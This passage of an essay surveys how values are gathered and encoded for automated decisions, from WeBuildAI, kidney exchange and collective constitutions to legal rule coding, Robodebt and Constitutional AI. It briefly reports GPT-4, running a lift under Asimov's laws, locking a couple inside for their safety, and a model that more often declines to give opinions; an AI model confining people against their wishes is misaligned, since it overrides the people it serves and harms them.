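People in several of these camps reason about morality by comparing their principles with their judgements about particular cases and revising whichever they trust less, until the two fit. Nelson Goodman described this method for logic in 1955, and Rawls later named it reflective equilibrium.

Suppose a recruiter believes that applicants need a degree or four years in a similar job. One applicant has neither but ran her parents' shop. The recruiter feels sure that this woman deserves an interview, so she widens the principle to cover any work with the same duties. Then she notices that she marked a man down for his accent. She can't find a principle she accepts that supports this judgement, so she gives it up. In effect, the method answers the regress with circular reasoning, but the circle is large and contains many beliefs that support each other.

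Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, built a version of this process for a food charity in Pittsburgh. Participants compared pairs of organisations and chose which one should receive a donation, and a program learned a model from their choices. They could then write an explicit scoring rule and go back to compare more pairs. One volunteer found that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. He decided that size shouldn't matter and tested this on new cases. A staff member had a harder conflict to resolve. Her written rule favoured poor areas, but her choices gave more weight to travel time. She kept the model based on her choices because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. She could as reasonably have concluded that her daily habits were at fault, since the method exposed the conflict but didn't show which side to revise.

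Richard Brandt and other critics object that making beliefs consistent does not make them credible if they were not credible to begin with. If every recruiter distrusts the colleges that group B attended, the principle "prefer graduates of well-known colleges" will fit their judgements, and nothing will prompt them to change it. Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett made a similar point about logic in 1980, arguing that some gamblers would still believe after reflection that a run of losses makes a win more likely.

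Norman Daniels replied that people should also test their views against background theories and facts, including evidence about how a prejudice arose. Such evidence would help the recruiters, but they have none about graduates they never hired. The objection seems right about like-minded people reflecting among themselves. It is somewhat weaker if the group includes people from those colleges, who are likely to bring different judgements.

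### Kidneys and public opinion

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to use the public's values to break ties in a kidney exchange. In these exchanges, patients whose willing donors are a poor match for them swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

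They asked 100 online workers which facts about a patient a policy ought and ought not to consider. Age, health-related behaviour and general health came up most often as things to consider. Another 289 workers then saw eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Each worker chose who should get a kidney in all 28 possible pairs. The researchers combined the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each type of patient a score *p* so that:

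P(people choose *i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The healthy young patient who rarely drank won 94 per cent of his comparisons and scored 1. The old heavy drinker with cancer won 6 per cent and scored 0.003. These scores measure how predictably people choose one patient over another. They don't mean that people consider the first patient's life over 300 times as valuable, which is one reason Freedman and colleagues used them only to break ties.

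In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the new weights. With the weights, patients of the most favoured type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured type. Almost all the change affected patients who were already hard to match, as many with blood type O are. Evenly spaced scores in the same order gave nearly the same results, so the ranking mattered far more than the exact numbers.

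No one took part as a patient, donor or doctor, and Freedman and colleagues advise against using the weights in a real exchange. The survey also recorded a winner in each of its 8,092 comparisons, so participants had no way to indicate that they would rather draw lots. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* raises this kind of problem about assigning pupils to schools, arguing that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. In the hiring case, a survey about whom to interview would not record an applicant's view that the firm should offer training.

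### Stakeholders who vote through models

Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with 23 people who had a direct stake, drawn from the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. The participants built models of their own views. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. A recipient gets no points for last place in a ranking, one for second-last and so on, and the recipient with the most points overall comes top. A member of staff makes the final decision.

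The participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. The software used the average of their suggestions and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Participants | Votes out of 100 | Votes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

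Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 when one organisation gets everything, fell from 68 under the staff's own decisions to 42. More food went to poor areas, and the typical journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. This is a good result by the charity's own aims, but the test cannot show how staff would use the recommendations.

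The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how donations reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Nearly all participants were white. One volunteer called the algorithm fair because people had built it together, but trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty. A hiring firm that consulted only recruiters, managers and current employees would similarly leave out the applicants it had wrongly rejected.

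### Choosing a jury

When people who label data disagree, developers usually train on the majority's answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets the user decide whose answers count. The user sets the makeup of a 12-person jury by gender, race and political affiliation. The software then draws matching labellers and uses a trained model to predict how each would judge a new online comment. It repeats the draw 100 times to get a stable result.

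Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries, of which the researchers could analyse 16. These juries had 2.9 times the original data's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. On average, they reversed 13.6 per cent of an ordinary classifier's decisions about which comments were toxic, and the reversals tended to involve comments the labellers had disagreed about.

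The jurors never see the comments, and the data contained too few people with some combinations of traits that moderators wanted. A larger problem is that whoever picks the jury can determine the verdict. Gordon and colleagues accept that a user could leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and they don't guarantee fair outcomes. They recommend publishing each jury's make-up so that others can object to it. This improves on a hidden majority, but a hiring manager could still try several juries and publish the one whose shortlist she liked.

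### Public input to a model's principles

Some developers train language models to follow a written list of principles, which they call a constitution. Huang and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. After removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet, they had 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus":

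GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose group 1 is twice the size of group 2, and 95 per cent of group 1 but only 40 per cent of group 2 support a statement. The statement has 77 per cent support overall but scores only 0.38. The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85 per cent support in each group. Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as the one written by Anthropic, whose model they were training.

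The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. But it was slightly worse at reflecting the opinions of every part of the American political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

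*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose also govern the rest. The consensus score partly answers the objection, since either group can block a statement. But it protects only the groups that the software finds, so a small minority spread across both groups can't block anything. The researchers also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. They left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict, and this matters a great deal for hiring because the difficult part is choosing between principles that each sound reasonable alone.

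OpenAI kept more of the decision for itself, consulting the public without giving it any authority over the outcome. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model ranked the same answers according to the company's written rules and agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers, with help from AI, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. All the participants could read English, and nobody asked them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

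Companies also still write principles themselves. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic published a 79-page constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 and describes it as an account of the company's own intentions. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a national language model has a democratic legitimacy that commercial ones can't claim, and proposes repeatedly drafting, testing and criticizing the national model's constitution. Repetition seems wise, because OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI Grant Program Update* reports that teams funded by the company found that public opinion often changed, even from day to day.

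Selection by lot, or sortition, could make the participants more representative. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses it to bring the people whose preferences train a model closer to the make-up of the American adult population. The paper evaluates the resulting models against the public constitution from Huang and colleagues' study, so anyone who doubts that earlier consultation has little reason to accept this one.

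### When votes go round in circles

Even a perfectly representative group may have no collective preference. Suppose three people at the firm rank three rules for group B's shortlist. The finance manager wants few wasted interviews. Failing that, he wants a rule the firm can check without auditing every rejected applicant.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of recruitment | Equal error rates (42 people) | Equal predictive value (39) | Equal selection rates (58) |
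| Finance manager | Equal predictive value (39) | Equal selection rates (58) | Equal error rates (42) |
| Equality officer | Equal selection rates (58) | Equal error rates (42) | Equal predictive value (39) |

Two of the three prefer equal error rates to equal predictive value, two prefer equal predictive value to equal selection rates, and two prefer equal selection rates to equal error rates. Each of the three passes the coherence test, but a single person with these majority preferences would fail it. If they vote on one pair of rules and then vote between the winner and the remaining rule, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose which rule wins.

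There would be no cycle if each person had a favourite number of people from group B and liked a list less the further it was from that number. One rule would then beat both others. The finance manager breaks this pattern by preferring both 39 and 58 to 42. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general when there are three or more options. He showed that a voting rule must copy one person's ranking if it meets three conditions. It must always produce a consistent ranking, whatever the voters' rankings are, it must respect unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

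The Borda rule avoids dictatorship by giving up the last condition. Lee and colleagues give an example in which one voter ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Option *b* wins with three points, against two for *a* and one for *c*. If *c* drops out, *a* and *b* tie, although neither voter has changed how they rank those two. In the charity's case, adding or removing a recipient that nobody favours could therefore change who gets the food.

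Asking people how strongly they feel provides more information than asking for a ranking. In a follow-up to its survey, OpenAI had participants rate what an answer should do or avoid on a scale from −10 to 10. Participants could also add their own criteria, though nobody else rated those. Adding up such ratings assumes that one person's 10 means as much as another's.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

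A similar problem arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to treat this like uncertainty about facts and score an action *a* with a version of the expected utility formula, in which moral theories *T* take the place of outcomes:

EC(*a*) = Σ P(*T*) · value of *a* according to *T*

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend expected choiceworthiness (EC) in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for theories whose values can be compared. Its appeal is that an improbable theory can still count when an action would be terrible according to that theory. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a policy gravely wrongs people has a reason to avoid it, even if she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is merely slightly convenient.

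The main objection to weighting theories by their probability is that they may not share a scale. Suppose a manager gives a 60 per cent probability to a theory that counts only the shortlist's utility score, and 40 per cent to one that counts only the gap between the groups. Interviewing six more qualified people from group A adds 24 units to the score and widens the gap by 10 percentage points. If a point is worth one unit, the weighted gain is 0.6 × 24 = 14.4 and the weighted loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should interview them. If a point is worth four units, the weighted loss is 16, so she should not. Neither the theories nor her probabilities determine how many units a point is worth.

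MacAskill and colleagues suggest rescaling such theories so that their values are equally spread out, and using the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. With only two options, rescaling always favors the option ranked higher by the more probable theory, even if the choice is trivial under that theory and grave under the other. The manager would then interview the six people from group A, however bad the wider gap was under the second theory.

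## How faithfully can a written rule be turned into program code or training labels?

Suppose the managers agree on a written rule. Somebody then has to encode it as program code, training labels or instructions that a system can apply. The encoding is unreliable if different people's versions of the rule give different results for the same applicant, and invalid if it doesn't capture what the rule means. Programmers who misunderstand the rule in the same way can write programs that give the same results for every applicant but are all wrong.

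### Writing a rule in logic

The firm's written rule says that applicants need a degree or four years in a similar job. Suppose it also excludes anyone who lied on the application form. To encode these rules, a programmer defines the terms, states the conditions and what follows from them, adds the exceptions, and decides which rule takes priority when two conflict.

Some legal researchers do this in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic has symbols for duties, permissions and bans, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a weaker one. In this first attempt at the firm's rule, [O] means "obligatory", [F] means "forbidden" and the arrow means "normally leads to":

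- r1: degree ⇒ [O] interview
- r2: four years in a similar job ⇒ [O] interview
- r3: lied on the form ⇒ [F] interview
- r3 > r1, r3 > r2

If an applicant has a degree but lied, r1 requires an interview and r3 forbids one. The last line gives r3 priority, so the program concludes that the interview is forbidden. Without that line, it would reach no conclusion, because in this logic a conclusion needs a rule whose conditions are met, and every opposing rule must either have an unmet condition or be weaker.

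This version is neat but wrong. The written rule says what an applicant *needs*, which is a minimum. The code obliges the firm to interview everybody who meets the minimum, and contains nothing about the people who don't. A better version starts from a general ban and makes exceptions with [P], which means "permitted":

- r0: applicant ⇒ [F] interview
- r1: degree ⇒ [P] interview
- r2: four years in a similar job ⇒ [P] interview
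- r3: lied on the form ⇒ [F] interview
- r1 > r0, r2 > r0, r3 > r1, r3 > r2

The logic also includes strict rules, which allow no exceptions and suit definitions such as "a master's degree is a degree". Defeaters block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. A rule can also state what the firm owes if it breaks a duty, such as a written explanation.

But none of these symbols defines "similar job". The applicant who ran her parents' shop for ten years satisfies r2 if the programmer defines similarity by duties, but not if it is defined by job titles. The written rule doesn't contain a definition, so the programmer has to supply one, which the program then applies to every applicant.

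### One speed limit, 52 programs

Even a simple numerical rule such as a speed limit can produce very different results when different people turn it into code. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the same driving data and asked each to write a program that would issue mock speeding tickets. The programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*. At the strict end, a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour's commute, on a route with at most two police cars and often none.

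The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, and they had two weeks for the task (Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013)). The speed data came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers supplied realistic speed limits for the route.

Careful programmers can disagree about how to encode a speed limit. Suppose the limit is 30 miles per hour and six consecutive readings of a driver's speed are 29, 31, 33, 30, 37 and 38.

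| How the programmer reads the law | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit is an offence | 4 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit is an offence | 2 |
| As above, but the driver must exceed the limit by more than 5 mph | 1 |
| As above, but by more than 10 mph | 0 |

Lawmakers had no reason to choose between these readings because they expected a police officer at the roadside to see a car once and stop it once. Police also usually tolerate speeds 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. Some of the students told to apply the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would.

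Another group received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. The specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

The students were not lawyers, and nobody had to pay the tickets. A real police force would presumably notice a program that fined a commuter 500 times and agree on a better way to count. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much the law leaves open than of how a finished system would behave. Still, a contractor might make these choices without anyone in authority knowing. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the results are a reason to be wary of outsourcing such work, because small details in the code can require a decision by someone with the power to make rules. The students seem to have understood the problem. When asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed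 by their own programs, all but one said no, and she would have agreed if she could add a secret exception for herself.

### Three versions of the Copyright Act

Legal training does not remove the problem. In late 2020, Australian researchers had three legally trained assistants encode parts of their country's Copyright Act in a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, each spent up to 7.5 hours alone encoding four sections that permit "fair dealing" with other people's work for purposes such as study, parody or news reporting. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on a list of key terms. They then worked alone on three other sections, which define copyright and its infringement.

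The researchers measured the similarity of each pair of encodings by dividing the number of shared terms by the average number of terms in the two. If one coder used 40 terms and another used 60, with five in common, the similarity would be 5/50, or 10 per cent. They compared whole rules in the same way. Then they tidied the files by hand, for instance by standardising capital letters and verb tenses and removing words like "the", and compared them again.

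| | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on key terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The 4.27 per cent figure understates how much the coders agreed. Tidying raised it to almost 40 per cent, so more than a third of the apparent disagreement about terms came from spelling and grammar. The improvement in the second week is also partly due to all three coders starting with the same list of terms. Because there were only three coders, who worked on different sections each week, the study cannot establish how much such a meeting would help other people.

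Different rules can also have the same effect. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. The Act grants a rental right for literary works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote this as a single rule containing the word "not", while another wrote three rules and used a priority to make the exception. Both versions work, but a program that compares their text will count them as different.

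Encodings can also become more similar while becoming less legally correct. The Act permits fair dealing for "research or study", which one coder treated as a single term and another split in two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the split follows the law more closely. If all three coders had used the single term, their encodings would have been more similar but worse, much as a shared prejudice can raise kappa. The Act also lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider, and one of the three coders encoded these as ordinary facts instead of duties.

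The researchers also could not check the encodings against an official answer. Only the courts can settle what an Australian statute means, and they rule only on disputes between real parties, so a programmer cannot ask them in advance.

### Where the errors come from

Most of the trouble in these two experiments has one of four sources.

| Source of error | Example from driving or copyright | Example from hiring |
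|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | What counts as "sufficient acknowledgement" of a work | Which jobs are "similar" |
| Ambiguity | Which work "the first-mentioned work" refers to | "A degree or four years' experience and a driving licence" |
| Missing discretion | Whether to overlook 2 mph over the limit | Whether to interview someone who is a month short of four years |
| Missing facts | Whether the driver was rushing a patient to hospital | Whether a gap in a CV was due to illness |

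A vague term has clear cases and an uncertain edge, which is part of what Hart meant by open texture. The copyright coders marked such terms with an asterisk and a note that a person needed to interpret them. This is honest, but the program then reaches no decision in the cases where people most want help. Lists can be vague as well. Under the Act, the matters a court must consider when deciding whether someone authorised an infringement "include" three things. A programmer who turns these into a three-item checklist misstates the law, because the court may consider others.

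An ambiguous sentence has two or more distinct meanings. The hiring example could mean that everyone needs a licence, or that only people without a degree do. A graduate who can't drive qualifies only on the second reading. The programmer has to choose a reading when placing the brackets in the code, and may not notice having done so. This is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because whoever wrote the rule can usually say which meaning they intended.

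Discretion is harder to restore, because it often isn't written down. The written speed limit, for example, doesn't include the police's tolerance of minor speeding. In the experiment, the car sometimes went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set at the limit, so a program without any tolerance would punish drivers for something they can hardly avoid. A programmer can add a 5 mph margin, but then drivers may learn to treat the higher speed as the limit. Officers can also use their discretion to favour people they like, so a fixed margin might be fairer if they had been letting off mostly drivers from one group.

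Even a perfect rule will fail if the system lacks the facts needed to apply it. A car that slides through a stop sign on snow may record a stop because its wheels stopped turning. Software that reads CVs can't take account of the reason for an employment gap unless the form has a field for it. The danger is that a programmer will fill in the missing fact with a convenient assumption.

### Robodebt

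The Australian government did this on a large scale with its Robodebt welfare system, which it ran from 2015 to 2019. The benefit people could claim depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the government's tax records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software divided the recorded income evenly across the fortnights, compared the result with what each person had reported, and treated a difference as a sign that the person owed money.

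A person might have no work for half the year and then earn $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly reports no income. Averaging her annual income of $26,000 would assign her $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar above $100 a fortnight (a simplified version of such rules), the software would calculate that she had been overpaid $450 in each of those 13 fortnights and owed $5,850. To disprove the debt, she would have to find evidence of what she had earned several years earlier.

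The software applied the same method to everyone, so it would have scored very well on any measure of agreement between runs. But the law did not allow officials to establish a debt by averaging alone, as the government accepted in court in 2019. By then the government had raised hundreds of thousands of false debts. It later settled a class action for more than A$1.8 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts.

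A programmer checking the code against its specification might have found no fault, because the specification was wrong. This was probably more than a misunderstanding. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) cites later assessments that blamed the design partly on a wish to be "tough on welfare". The developers could have used standards offered by lawyers and state officials, but they prioritized an efficient design that saved the government money. Better translation would not have been enough, since some of the people in charge seem to have preferred the wrong rule.

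Programmers can also add a rule by accident. Escher and colleagues describe a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars". The word did not appear in any of the relevant laws or administrative guidance.

### Judging facts and judging violations

Instead of writing code, the firm could pay people to label several thousand applications and train a model on their answers. Suppose the rule is to reject any CV with an unexplained gap, careless spelling or no relevant experience. The firm could collect descriptive labels, which record whether each feature is present, and use software to apply the rule. Or it could collect normative labels, which record whether the CV breaks the rule. Both methods ought to give the same results, since the rule depends only on the three features.

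Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people's factual labels and their judgments of whether a rule was broken are not interchangeable. They invented four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a pet code for dogs in a block of flats, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. For each rule, they hired online workers to label 2,000 photographs or short texts. Twenty people answered factual questions about each item without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three features. Another twenty read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

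In all four settings, people found more violations when asked about facts than when asked whether the item broke the rule. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. With a 15-point gap, if ten of twenty people asked about facts reported a banned feature, about seven of twenty asked about the rule would say the item broke it.

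In separate tests of each item, the two groups differed significantly on 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals. They differed on 63 per cent of the meals whose features people disagreed about. With only twenty labels per group, each test could detect only large differences, so smaller differences probably affected many more items.

People who see the rule may label differently because they know more about the situation. A skirt may seem short for an office but not for a party. To test this, the researchers gave a third group the same factual questions with some context, for example that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones in every setting. For meals and pets, the context made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether people were asked about compliance or violation,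 or whether they gave their verdict before or after considering the facts.

Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire. People who answered three separate questions had three chances to report a banned feature by mistake, compared with one for people who gave a single verdict. At an error rate of 5 per cent per question, the factual method would produce a false violation for about 14 per cent of harmless items (1 − 0.95³). The factual group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often, but careless answers could contribute to that too, because the other group chose features only as reasons for a verdict.

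Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the answers differ because people weigh mistakes differently in the two tasks. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is inaccurate, but saying that it breaks the rules could make its owner lose their home. This explanation fits the threshold formula for shortlisting. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, a labeller should be at least 75 per cent sure before reporting a violation, compared with 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad. A labeller who is 60 per cent sure that the dog is large would then answer yes to the factual question and no to the question about the rule, without being confused about either. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

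Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate than models trained on normative labels, and reported more false violations, when both were tested on new items for which people had given direct verdicts. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, switching a small model to normative labels raised its accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels raised it by 2.1 per cent. However, results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

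These figures depend on taking the direct verdict as the right answer, which someone could reasonably dispute. If the pet code bans large dogs and the dog is large, the lenient labeller has made an exception that the code doesn't contain. On this view, the factual method enforces the rule as written, and the people who saw the rule introduced a bias of their own. Balagopalan and colleagues consider the direct verdict arguably correct because such systems aim to reproduce human judgement, but they accept that the best order for judging facts and violations is an open question. They also point out that juries usually return a verdict without first listing the facts they accept.

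A firm that wants to correct its recruiters can't assume that their leniency is wise, especially if they extend it mainly to people from group A. But it needs to know which question its labellers answered. If it bought ready-made factual labels to train a model that rejects applicants, the model could be harsher than anyone at the firm intended. Balagopalan and colleagues want dataset publishers to disclose the exact question, and they advise users to test models on direct verdicts from their own setting. Their evidence comes from paid online workers and invented rules, so the gap between factual labels and direct verdicts may be larger or smaller for trained recruiters or judges.

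### Can better drafting and mixed teams close the gap?

A programmer could object that these experiments show what happens when people encode a rule badly. The participants worked alone, from texts not written with software in mind. The agreed list of terms in the copyright study and the checked specification in the speeding study both made encodings more alike. Governments could go further by keeping libraries of standard legal terms, publishing the code for others to inspect, and checking each encoding against decided court cases.

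Code can also be easier to check and update when it follows the structure of the law. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for French tax law. Its designers tried to follow the tax code clause by clause, so that the program reaches its answer by the steps set out in the law. A tax lawyer who doubts a result can look for the clause that produced it. If Parliament amends a section, the programmer has a better idea of which part to change.

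A more ambitious proposal is to draft a law and its code at the same time. If the programmer asks whether two minutes of continuous speeding is one offence or many, the drafter can put the answer in the law. The legislature then makes a choice that a contractor might otherwise have made unnoticed. This seems the best remedy for ambiguity, but drafters who want code that runs will tend to prefer strict categories to words like "reasonable", and so give up the flexibility of a standard.

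Medicine has decades of experience turning written rules into code, because hospitals want software that reminds doctors what a clinical guideline recommends for a particular patient. *Computerizing Guidelines to Improve Care and Patient Outcomes* (1995) describes an early attempt by William Tierney and colleagues to program an American guideline on heart failure. They found that the guideline often lacked definitions the software needed, such as how to grade the severity of a symptom, and that it did not cover patients who had other illnesses or took other drugs. A doctor reading the guideline could fill these gaps from training and experience.

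In *Representing Clinical Guidelines in GLIF* (1998), Vimla Patel and colleagues studied who fills such gaps and how. GLIF is a standard format for sharing guidelines between computer systems. Doctors who encoded a guideline added medical knowledge that the text did not state, while computer scientists stayed close to the wording. When the two groups worked together, their versions were consistent and combined both kinds of knowledge. This supports the common advice to put a subject expert on every team.

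Escher and colleagues tested the same advice in law, with much worse results. They asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell ordinary people how the law applied to them. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The researchers chose a passage with both precise and open-ended provisions and collected over 100 hours of recordings of the teams at work.

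Even the teams with a legal expert mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is. The lawyers and computer scientists approached the statute differently and had no good way to combine their approaches. Participants didn't recognise the errors in their own tools, and the computer scientists in particular were too confident that the tools would be useful. Someone who wrongly concludes from such a tool that she can't get relief from her debts may never consult a lawyer who could correct the mistake.

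The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Patel and colleagues examined how people represented a guideline and whether their versions were consistent, which is an easier standard to meet than giving correct advice to a stranger. Escher and colleagues studied students who had little time and no training in each other's field. Experienced teams with months to work and a set of test cases would probably do better. But Escher and colleagues note that many real legal tools are also built by people without such training on short deadlines, so their results suggest that a firm may not get reliable tools just by adding a lawyer to the team.

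### Language models as translators

Language models can now draft an encoding in seconds. In *From Text to Structure* (2023), Samyar Janatian and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn articles of Quebec legislation into step-by-step decision paths. Evaluators compared these blind with handmade paths and rated 60 per cent of the model's versions as equivalent or better. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (2025), Elias Horner and colleagues used language models to translate an Australian consumer code for telephone companies into the same logic as the hiring example. They reported promising agreement with an expert's version, especially when they worded the instructions well.

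Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, so the 60 per cent figure probably understates what they can do. Scoring them is the harder problem. If researchers compare a model's code with one expert's encoding, the model can lose marks for a different but equally valid version and gain marks for repeating the expert's mistake. The three copyright coders would also have scored badly if their versions had been compared with one another in this way.

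Because drafting code with a model takes little effort, a firm could usefully check its rule by having several models encode it independently, running all the versions on the same 200 applications, and examining the applicants on whom they disagree. If half of the versions accept the woman from the shop and half reject her, the firm learns that "similar job" needs a definition before any of the programs goes into use. The firm learns much less if all the versions reject her, because models trained on similar text may have encoded the same assumption that a job must have a title.

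## How consistently do language models apply norms written in plain language?

A firm can also write its rule in plain English instead of programming it. Current language models can apply a rule such as "applicants need a degree or four years in a similar job" directly to an applicant's file. The firm can include the rule in the model's instructions, train a model on it, or have one model check another's recommendations against it. No programmer has to define "similar job", but the model has to interpret the phrase for each file and may interpret it differently from one file to the next.

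### From a written principle to a reward

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known way of training on written principles in *Constitutional AI* (2022). It has six main steps:

1. A model that follows instructions, including harmful ones, answers a set of risky requests.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle, drawn at random, and the original model rewrites the answer. They repeat this several times with new principles.
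3. The developers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each request, and a judge model decides which fits a randomly drawn principle better.
5. The developers train a preference model on these verdicts, so that it can give any answer a score.
6. The new model writes more answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for the fourth step. They still used human judgments to train the model to be helpful, but all the judgments about harmlessness came from a model.

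The score is the reward. Preference models usually rely on a version of the Bradley–Terry formula from the kidney study, in which the gap between two answers' scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂, determines how often the judge should prefer the first:

P(judge prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Suppose one answer recommends interviewing the woman who ran her parents' shop, and the other recommends rejecting her. If the judge prefers the first answer 95 per cent of the time, the answers' scores will end up about 2.9 points apart. If it prefers the first answer only 60 per cent of the time, because it sometimes goes by duties and sometimes by job titles, the gap will be about 0.4. Even a firmly worded principle therefore has much less effect on training if the judge interprets it inconsistently.

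### Different readings of the same rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this process to a legal system. Writing the principles is like legislating, the judge model's verdicts are like court decisions, and the training is like enforcement. But courts have precedents, appeals and records of what the legislature intended, and a judge model normally has nothing comparable. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 had to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. When told of an epidemic and a lockdown outside, it shut a couple in the lift for their own safety.

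To measure how consistently language models apply rules written in plain language, researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Five openly available models judged whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations with ChatGPT complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about universal equality and one requiring an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent.

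Unanimity among five judges is a strict test. If each judge departed at random from a shared reading in 13 per cent of cases, the five would fail to agree about half the time. Occasional slips could therefore explain the results for some of the 20 rules, but the 85 per cent figure would require each judge to depart from the shared reading about a third of the time. The wording probably contributed, because Anthropic wrote these principles for choosing the better of two answers, and He and colleagues turned them into requirements that every answer must meet. It is hard to say, for example, whether an answer about a spreadsheet formula indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

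Lawyers deal with unclear statutes partly by agreeing on how to read them, so He and colleagues gave the judges 12 strategies based on legal practice. One was to read a rule narrowly, by its wording, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) · log₂ *P*(*y*)

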